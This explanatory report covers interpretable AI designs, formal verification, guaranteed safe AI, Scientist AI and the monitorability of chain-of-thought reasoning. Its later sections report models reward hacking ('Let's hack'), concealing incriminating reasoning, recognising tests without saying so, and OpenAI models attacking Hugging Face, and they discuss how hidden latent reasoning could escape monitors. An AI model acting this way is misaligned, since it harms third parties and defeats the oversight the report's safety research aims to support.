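Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights (the parameters that connect parts of the network) in each matrix to zero. The model starts out dense, with all its weights in use, and becomes sparser during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard for the network to spread a concept across many neurons. A mixture-of-experts model is not sparse in this sense, because nearly all its weights are nonzero.

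The team trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the network as it could without spoiling the answers. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with similar loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

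Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism, and it suggests that researchers can learn something about ordinary models by studying sparse ones.

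The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought it would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took about a day of a researcher's time.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights in OpenAI's coding model, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in the small dense transformer Pythia-70m. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. This supports the claim about readability, though only for small models.

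Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as a dense model of similar ability.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept-bottleneck model passes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people have named. The largest language model of this kind described here is Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The start-up Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and, in the post *Steerling-8B* (2026), called it the first interpretable model able to trace any token to its context, human concepts and training data.

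Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report from June 2026, explains how it works. The company first built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". It then trained the model to predict which concepts appear in each passage. An ordinary transformer sends its final vector, h, straight to the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Steerling first splits that vector into parts:

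h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model learns the unnamed concepts by itself to capture what the labels miss. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder. If "cream" has a score of 5, for example, the named concepts might supply 3, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

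Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differed in their data and training recipes. A better test in the report compared models trained with and without the concept layer, across a more than 1,000-fold range of computation. The layer, which accounts for only 4% of Steerling's parameters, reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

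If these results hold up, this kind of interpretability requires little sacrifice, but it provides much less insight than weight sparsity does. The transformer that computes h is still a dense network, so a user can see which concepts raised the score of a token but not how the model arrived at those concepts. Guide Labs also measures how much of each prediction passes through the concept layer, but it counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could get a perfect score without using any named concepts.

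The main outside criticism, a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The exact sum weakens this objection, because a concept's contribution does change the score. But the "Risk and Danger" concept may come to carry other information too, because that helps the model predict text. Guide Labs acknowledges this problem, known as concept leakage, and tries to limit it by sometimes replacing the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels during training. The forum post reports no experiments, so the evidence for Steerling still comes mainly from its developer's own measurements.

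*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), from the AI company Pathway, proposes BDH, an architecture meant to connect the transformer with models of the brain. The team studied individual synapses, the connections between BDH's neurons. They also designed a version called BDH-GPU, which suggests that even a brain-inspired design has to accommodate existing chips. Researchers would need to compare BDH with a well-tuned transformer at equal computation to learn how much performance, if any, BDH gives up. An outside group would also need to check whether its synapses represent what they appear to represent.

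### The penalty at frontier scale

The table converts the penalty for weight sparsity into dollars for three training runs. It assumes, as before, that an H100 averages 320 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The sizes of the first two runs come from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the third is hypothetical.

| Dense training run | Operations | Dense cost | 100 times | 1,000 times |
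| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The size of Steerling-8B's | 6.5 × 10^22 | $0.11 million | $11 million | $110 million |
| The size of DeepSeek's V3-Base | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.7 million | $570 million | $5.7 billion |
| A frontier run | 10^26 | $174 million | $17 billion | $174 billion |

The dense frontier run would take 100,000 GPUs about 36 days. Training a sparse model of similar ability on the same GPUs would take ten years at the lower penalty and 99 years at the higher one. A company that now spends $5 billion a year on serving customers would need at least $500 billion a year to serve them with the sparse model. At the scale of Steerling, however, a large laboratory could afford the experiment.

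These estimates may overstate how much computation sparse models need. The training programs still multiplied by the weights that were set to zero, so much of the computation was probably wasted. Many neurons also stopped responding to any input during training, which better methods might prevent. Gao and colleagues found that wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, so the trade-off between capability and interpretability may improve with size.

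The figures in the table may also understate the disadvantages of building models to be interpretable. Most of the models had eight layers, and they processed at most 256 tokens at a time and were trained only on Python. The team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Training on more text generally made the circuits larger, which is a concern for models trained on trillions of tokens. The penalty for SoLU without normalisation also grew with model size. The table leaves out the work of interpreting the finished model, whose circuits would be far larger than the one for quotation marks.

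### Three parts of the price

It matters where this penalty comes from, because only some of it results from the path the field has taken.

Part of the inefficiency is intrinsic, because a network that cannot use superposition probably needs more neurons for the same quality, whatever chip it runs on. SoLU models without normalisation give a rough idea of this loss, because they ran on the same chips as ordinary transformers with nearly the same software. They performed like models 30–50% smaller, and SoLU is a much milder restriction than setting 999 weights in 1,000 to zero. Some of the hardware inefficiency is also intrinsic. Gao and colleagues point out that a chip needs extra space for wiring if any number may have to travel to any other place, so even a chip designed for sparse models could not fit as much arithmetic as one designed for dense blocks.

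Another part of the penalty comes from a lack of chip and software support for skipping zeros. On an H100, a program that skips them has to use the slower general-purpose units, and the team found that this saves time only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. If the program's running time is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, a model with 0.1% of its weights nonzero would run about ten times as fast as it does now. The penalty for running it would then fall to a factor of 10–100.

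Training is harder to speed up. Each weight matrix requires one large multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Skipping zeros speeds up two of the three. The third calculates the gradient for every weight, including those currently at zero, because the program uses these gradients to decide which weights to keep. Even if the other two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast, which would still leave a 33- to 333-fold penalty. The team thinks approximations might reduce this penalty but has not shown that they work.

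The rest of the disadvantage comes from a lack of tuning, since researchers have spent far longer finding good settings for dense networks than for sparse ones. Rudin describes the same handicap in image recognition, where the techniques that make ordinary networks easy to train did not yet exist for her interpretable ones. She adds that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods. Nobody can say in advance how much the disadvantage would shrink with more tuning.

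The parts of the penalty that come from missing support and missing tuning are effects of path dependence. They would be smaller if the field had spent the past decade on sparse networks, but the intrinsic loss would remain. If better chips and software eventually reduced the penalty tenfold and better tuning reduced it another fivefold, a penalty of 100–1,000 times would fall to 2–20 times. That would mean path dependence had caused most of the original penalty. Yet a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computation would still need at least another $10 billion a year, so removing the effects of path dependence might not be enough to make it switch.

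### Readable copies of existing models

Researchers can partly avoid this drawback by making an interpretable copy of a model, or of some of its layers, while customers keep using the original. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) applies one such method, the transcoder, to feed-forward layers. These layers are hard to analyse because a meaningful feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A transcoder is a wider replacement layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output with only a few of its own neurons active at a time.

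Gao and colleagues tried to copy a whole dense model, already trained, by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. Training rewarded the pair for matching the dense model's predictions even when a calculation began in one model and ended in the other. The researchers could then find a readable part of the sparse model, change it, and translate the change back to the dense model. When they altered the part that records the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test involving colons had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models.

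A company would pay for such a copy once, instead of paying the penalty every time a customer used the model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving more by training copies only on narrow but important kinds of text, such as those involving deception or refusals. Researchers could learn little from a narrow copy about anything else the model does.

Rudin's objection to explanations applies here, since a copy is a second model that may differ from the original. Bridges reduce this problem because researchers can make a change in the copy and see whether the original responds as expected. A copy that is wrong for one text in a hundred could still help them decide what to test, but it would be poor evidence that the original never does something, because any exceptions might be among the texts the copy gets wrong.

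## Systems built to be verified, and what they cost

Formal verification, unlike a readable copy, can prove that a model never does a certain thing, but someone must first state that thing mathematically, in a specification. The proof is a chain of logical steps, which a computer can check, showing from the system's definition that it meets the specification. Every proof has a range, the set of inputs and assumptions for which it holds. For example, a verifier might prove that a network recognises a stop sign in a particular photo even if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of full brightness. The proof covers all the photos altered in this way, far more than anyone could test, but not a new photo of the sign from another angle.

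### How verifiers bound a network's outputs

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest verifier computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, meaning the true output is always inside it, but it is too loose to prove the specification. The highest possible output is 1, because the two neurons are never active together.

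There are two ways to tighten the bound. The verifier can split the range at zero. When x is negative the first neuron is off, and when x is positive the second is off, so y is at most 1 in both halves. Or it can keep track of how each neuron depends on x by placing a straight line above it:

max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and leaves y ≤ 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general principle, which is to replace each operation in the network with one on simple shapes that are certain to contain all the true values. If the final shape meets the specification, so does the network.

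Larger networks make both methods harder. Every neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Straight-line bounds rule out most of them, but the bounds get looser with each layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. People who build verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept that the verifiers will sometimes fail to prove a true specification.

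### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the verifier must find a proof or a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) counted 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

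| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Typical specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | All sentences in a region of similar meaning get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turning advice over a range of flight conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel by up to 1/255 does not change the label |
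| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | The proposed settings break physical limits by no more than a small tolerance |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values do not change the label |

The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, and 37 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. The vision transformers were deliberately small, with two or three layers, because attention involves more complicated functions than those in the networks that verifiers handle best.

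Parameter counts can also overstate how much a proof covers, because some specifications for VGGNet16 let only one pixel change. In the sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the tiny network, so a sentence that the language model represents badly can fall outside the proof.

Networks that are easier to verify can be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained so that verifiers can prove their labels won't change when pixels change slightly. One design labelled 83.5% of test images correctly when its training allowed for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and the verifier could certify 66.0%. When the training allowed for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the certified share to 35.5%.

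Researchers working on language models have had to narrow the question. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a transformer with 124 million parameters. In the second layer, its method certified 47.9% of cases when inputs could change by 0.001, compared with 0.2% for an established method. This is real progress, but it concerns one operation near the start of a model from 2019.

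*BEAVER* (2025) was applied to models of 4 to 70 billion parameters by examining their possible answers instead of the network's internals. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. BEAVER explores these continuations and adds up the probabilities of the harmful and harmless answers it finds. If the harmful ones total 2% and the harmless ones 90%, the chance of a harmful answer must be between 2% and 10%. Exploring more continuations narrows that range. The tests covered leaked private information, insecure code and toxic language. The method works at this size because it only has to run the model, but each bound applies to one particular prompt, and users can write any number of others.

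The verifiers are also software and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Guaranteed safe AI

If nobody can verify a frontier model, developers might verify what it proposes to do. This is the central idea of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their systems have three parts besides the AI itself:

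- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is translating a program from C into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The specification requires both versions to behave the same way and the new one to lack certain security flaws. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. An ordinary large language model writes the translation, which is used only if the verifier can prove that it meets the specification.

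Dalrymple and colleagues say that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI, which may remain impossible to interpret. A large transformer can therefore propose the actions and even write the proofs. This is safe in principle because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program of a few hundred lines can do the checking, and people have to trust that program but not the transformer. Some versions of the agenda replace neural networks in important places with conventional software that is easier to verify, but the basic proposal leaves all four commitments in place.

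The world model is the hardest part to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide. A simulator learned by an opaque neural network, which is roughly what LeCun's programme would produce, ranks near the bottom. Models that experts have inspected line by line rank higher, as do models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics.

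Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. Suppose it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps according to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, the world model could be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps.

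### ARIA's change of direction

The largest public test of this idea is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs. He hoped successful examples would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only with such a gatekeeper.

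ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the strand that would have paid a team to develop AI systems for the gatekeeper. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as saying every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for verified control of physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. It explained that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not release dangerous AI openly, but that rapid progress had ruled this out.

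Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. It moved £18 million from the cancelled strand to software tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA still accepts applications for cybersecurity projects and reviews them quarterly, but expects to fund only a few.

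ARIA kept the verification tools through this change because they work with whatever AI is available. It dropped the specialised AI systems because fast progress in general-purpose models made them look redundant before anyone had built them. The cancelled funding was for fine-tuning, so even the original plan did not require a new architecture. This is only one agency's decision, but it suggests that verification is easier to fund as an addition to large transformers than as an alternative to them.

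### Scientist AI

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has proposed a larger change. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that developers should stop concentrating on agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals, and proposes a Scientist AI that would explain and predict events without goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), the guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's action is harmful and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

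Yoshua Bengio's website describes a formal safety argument for the central component, the Predictor. Training would push it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given all the data. The training statements would carry information about their source and standing. A language model that has read many press releases praising a drug learns to write that the drug works. The Predictor should treat each press release as evidence that a company made the claim. Suppose that 10% of such drugs work, and that companies issue a glowing press release for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The probability that the drug works, given the press release, is

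(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%

The safety argument is that a system trained to report such probabilities can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself, because it does not choose its answers to bring about any outcome. This argument applies to a Predictor that has learned the right probabilities. A real network would only approximate them, and its errors might matter most in unfamiliar situations.

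Dalrymple and colleagues describe Bengio's earlier version of the approach, in which large neural networks learn to estimate these probabilities and become more accurate with more computation. Scientist AI would therefore keep gradient training and scale, and it could use a transformer. But it would change the training objective and how developers prepare data, and it would give up the reinforcement learning that teaches models to pursue goals.

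Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, to build the system. It started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that its funding had passed $35 million by that August, a figure LawZero also gives. LawZero (2026) announced in July 2026 that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate "core components" at scale, which suggests that a complete large system is still some way off.

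### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. Engineers can model a power grid, but an AI that advises people or trades in markets affects human behaviour, which nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and can allow for a set of possible human actions instead of predicting one. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible.

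The first reply is sound, but a verifier that has to allow for more human behaviour can prove fewer actions safe. The second is weaker, because an AI might predict people well using an opaque network, which would not give anyone a world model they could inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict here.

A specification can also miss the harm that people care about. Developers can easily require that a robot never hit anyone, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harmful advice. They could use a measurable substitute, but a capable system may find actions that satisfy it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety also have to define what the AI should do, that AI systems can help find gaps in a draft specification, and that many useful specifications are simple. For example, a specification could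 bar a DNA synthesis machine from making certain known pathogens. These replies make a good case for verification in narrow tasks, but a much weaker one for a general-purpose assistant, because most of its possible harms are hard to list.

These systems are also less capable. A verifier rejects every action it cannot prove safe, including many that are safe. A Scientist AI has no goals, so it could not do the work companies buy agents to do. Bengio proposes using it as a guardrail, so that customers can keep their agents. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of guarantees to fall because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools for each new model. That seems plausible for software, where the specification changes slowly, but less so where every new use needs its own world model.

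Delay may be the most serious practical problem. HACMS, an American defence project, showed about a decade ago that formally verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. But Ammann acknowledges that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system. ARIA's plans were out of date within two years. Proponents answer that AI can now do much of the work, and the results of the 2026 competition offer some support for this. Vibecheck, which came second, was written in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. But faster proofs do not solve the other two problems, because people still have to decide what to prove and whether the world model is right.

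### What switching would involve

| Approach | What could stay | What developers would have to add | Published cost at frontier scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifying the whole network | Perhaps only gradient training | Much smaller networks or far better verifiers | None known |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The model, its training and its chips | A world model and specification for each use, and a verifier | None known |
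| Scientist AI as a guardrail | The existing agents | A second model with a new training objective | None known |
| Scientist AI instead of agents | Gradient training, scale and perhaps the transformer | A new training recipe and new products | None known |

ARIA's £59 million and LawZero's $35 million are research budgets, not estimates of what a full switch would cost. Rough calculations can still show which costs matter.

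One cost of guaranteed safe AI is generating proposals that the verifier rejects. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year serving customers, 5% of the work needs a guarantee, and one proposal in four passes. The company must generate four proposals on average for each one it uses, so this work costs $1 billion instead of $250 million. The extra $750 million is 15% of the serving budget. This estimate excludes the cost of running the verifier and, probably more important, of paying experts to build the world models.

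A guardrail requires running a second model. If judging an action takes as much computation as choosing it, every checked action takes twice the computation. A guardrail a tenth the size of the agent would add about 10%, but it might fail to recognise harms that the more capable agent could cause.

Someone also has to pay to train the guardrail. At the prices assumed earlier, a run the size of DeepSeek's V3-Base costs $5.7 million and a frontier run costs $174 million. LawZero has raised $35 million, which would cover the first. It would cover only a fifth of the second, even if LawZero spent nothing on salaries or failed experiments, although donated computing would help. A large laboratory could afford either run and keep selling its existing models while it found out whether the new one worked.

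## Whether a change of design would make AI safer

The safety argument for changing course runs roughly as follows:

1. Present models are hard to understand.
2. Developers could feasibly build a design that is easier to understand.
3. Systems that are easier to understand are safer.
4. So if lock-in keeps developers from building that design, it makes AI less safe.

The claim that a better design is within reach currently has the least support. Weight-sparse transformers are much easier to interpret but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Steerling's concept layer adds little computation but leaves most of the model hard to interpret, and guaranteed safe AI mostly keeps the existing model and checks its outputs. Someone may still find a design that is both interpretable and efficient, but nobody has published one at the scale of the leading models.

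Understanding an AI system makes it safer only if somebody uses that understanding to prevent or correct harm. There is some evidence that people do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reading the models' written reasoning did not stop the attack, but the policy analyst Peter Wildeford pointed out that it was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

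Both examples come from ordinary large models, so the claim that present models are hard to understand is only partly true. Nobody can read their parameters, but they write out much of their reasoning in words, and models with a different design might not.

### Reasoning that people can read

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, gives two reasons why written reasoning can reveal what a model is doing.

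Models write out their reasoning for two reasons. The first is necessity. In a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the bottom only as a token the model has written, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers provide must pass through the text. People can usually follow that text because pretraining teaches models to use words much as people do. The second reason is habit. Models often write down reasoning they could have done internally, but habit is weaker protection than necessity because further training can change it.

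Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have sometimes written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

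The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes what appears to be a gap between what a model recognises and what it writes. Anthropic trained one network to describe the internal vectors of Claude Opus 4.6 in English, and another to rebuild the vectors from the descriptions. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised that it was being tested more than 5% of the time, but in most of the evaluations it almost never wrote this down. The descriptions come from a separate network that may be wrong, so Rudin's objection to explanations applies to them too.

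### Measuring the room for hidden reasoning

The argument from necessity depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write something. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this as the longest chain of steps, each depending on the one before, between two points that people can read. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two sums.

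For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight transformer from Google, they calculated an upper limit of

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

This is 11,662 steps at 131,072 tokens, and doubling the text length adds only 20. The table applies the same figure to two hypothetical variants of the network.

| Variant | Longest hidden calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 11,662 steps |
| All layers run twice for each token | About 23,000 steps |
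| 1,000 unreadable thoughts before the answer | About 11.7 million steps |

These figures measure the room for hidden reasoning, and a model may not use all of it.

The changes developers have already made at scale seem fairly harmless by this measure. K3's linear-attention layers bring back recurrence, but the update for each token only multiplies the memory by one matrix and adds another. A program can combine these updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For a million tokens this takes 20 rounds, or fewer than 200 steps per layer and fewer than 14,000 for all 69 layers. An LSTM's updates can't be combined this way because each one depends nonlinearly on the previous memory, so its chain can be a million updates long.

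For other designs, the result depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared a diffusion model with the corresponding ordinary one. The diffusion model's opaque depth is 1.1 times that of the ordinary model if people can read what it passes from one round to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether a model's output counts as readable. It does if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material in that output, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or directly changed the model to treat the old ones as a different type of data. Developers can apply the rule before they train anything. But it deliberately ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, so a model's written reasoning could count as readable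 even if it had become gibberish.

### Hidden thoughts and looped layers

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the clearest example of reasoning without words. An ordinary model converts its final vector into one token, so when there are two plausible next steps it can write down only one. Coconut feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues found that this let it explore several branches of a problem side by side, and that it beat written reasoning on certain logic problems that need a lot of search.

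Later methods vary the idea. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes SoftCoT, in which a small assistant model supplies hidden thoughts to a larger one, and Soft Thinking, which feeds back a weighted mixture of token vectors. CODI trains a model with hidden steps to match one that writes its steps out. These experiments are small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and CODI in GPT-2 and in models of about 1 and 4 billion parameters, and K3 is 700 times as large as the largest of these.

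Part of the difficulty is that each hidden thought depends on the one before, so a training program cannot process them all at once, as it can with the tokens of an existing text. Recurrent networks had the same disadvantage on parallel chips. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* adds that models learn to reason partly from human writing, which contains no examples of hidden thoughts.

Looped transformers are a milder change. They run some layers more than once before generating each token. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer model runs its second and third layers three times, which gives it eight layers of processing. Raschka, who thinks the alarm about loops is exaggerated, points to Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and so is no deeper than an ordinary 44-layer model.

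The danger of a looped model depends on the number of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a survey of looped models, written by an AI system and mostly unchecked by the post's author. According to the survey, a 3.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32 loops, while the largest looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. But even modest extra depth may matter, since the post also cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers let a model do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. Its author is not very confident in the number, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

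### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence came largely from adversarial tests. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease "substantial".

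This does not clearly show that monitorability can fall without a new architecture, because The Information had reported that Astra loops some of its layers. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it. Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Outsiders cannot check either statement, because OpenAI has not published the architecture.

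DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence, because its reasoning became hard to read after a change in training alone. Korbak and colleagues later warned that scaling up reinforcement learning could make models' reasoning harder to read, and that training a model to make its reasoning look good could make the text less faithful to how it reaches decisions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists changes in data and continued scaling as further possible threats to monitoring.

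Astra also complicates the claim that easier understanding means greater safety. OpenAI said the model was better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If so, Astra became safer in one respect while becoming harder to observe. But the fall in flags is hard to interpret if the monitor relies on the model's reasoning, which now reveals less. These results may not hold for OpenAI's latest models, since Zvi's *AI #195* reports that the company has already released GPT-6.2 Astra.

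### Safety tools built for transformers

A new architecture could also make existing interpretability tools less useful. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) found that researchers had developed and tested these tools mostly on transformers. It lists basic open questions about state-space and recurrent models, including how they store information in memory and how to trace causes from one memory update to the next.

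Some tools for studying transformers would probably work on other designs. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It reported that the features of Mamba, a state-space model, and Pythia, a transformer, matched almost completely, and concluded that methods for transformers were likely to work on state-space models.

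The two dictionaries differed in size, however, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The study searched all of Pythia's features for the closest match to each Mamba feature, so Pythia's larger dictionary made a coincidental match more likely. If any one Pythia feature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking like a match by accident, the chance of at least one false match would be 71% with 12,288 independent candidates and 96% with 32,768. The paper acknowledges this weakness. The models were also tiny, with internal vectors of only 768 and 512 numbers, as implied by the dictionary sizes.

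Other tools need rebuilding. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrote Mamba's computation to separate out each earlier token's contribution, much as Dao and Gu's algebra does for Mamba-2. This let it adapt a method made for attention. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) discusses relevance propagation, which starts from a model's output and divides the credit among its inputs. Mamba needed special rules for this, partly because it multiplies signals. If 2 × 3 gives 6, there is no obvious way to split the 6 between the two factors, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero.

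Researchers can steer transformers by adjusting their internal values, but *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that interpretability research had brought few practical improvements to state-space models. Hybrids such as K3 pose a further problem because a name from page 1 may reach the answer through either a full-attention layer or a fading memory, and a tool that follows only one route will miss the other.

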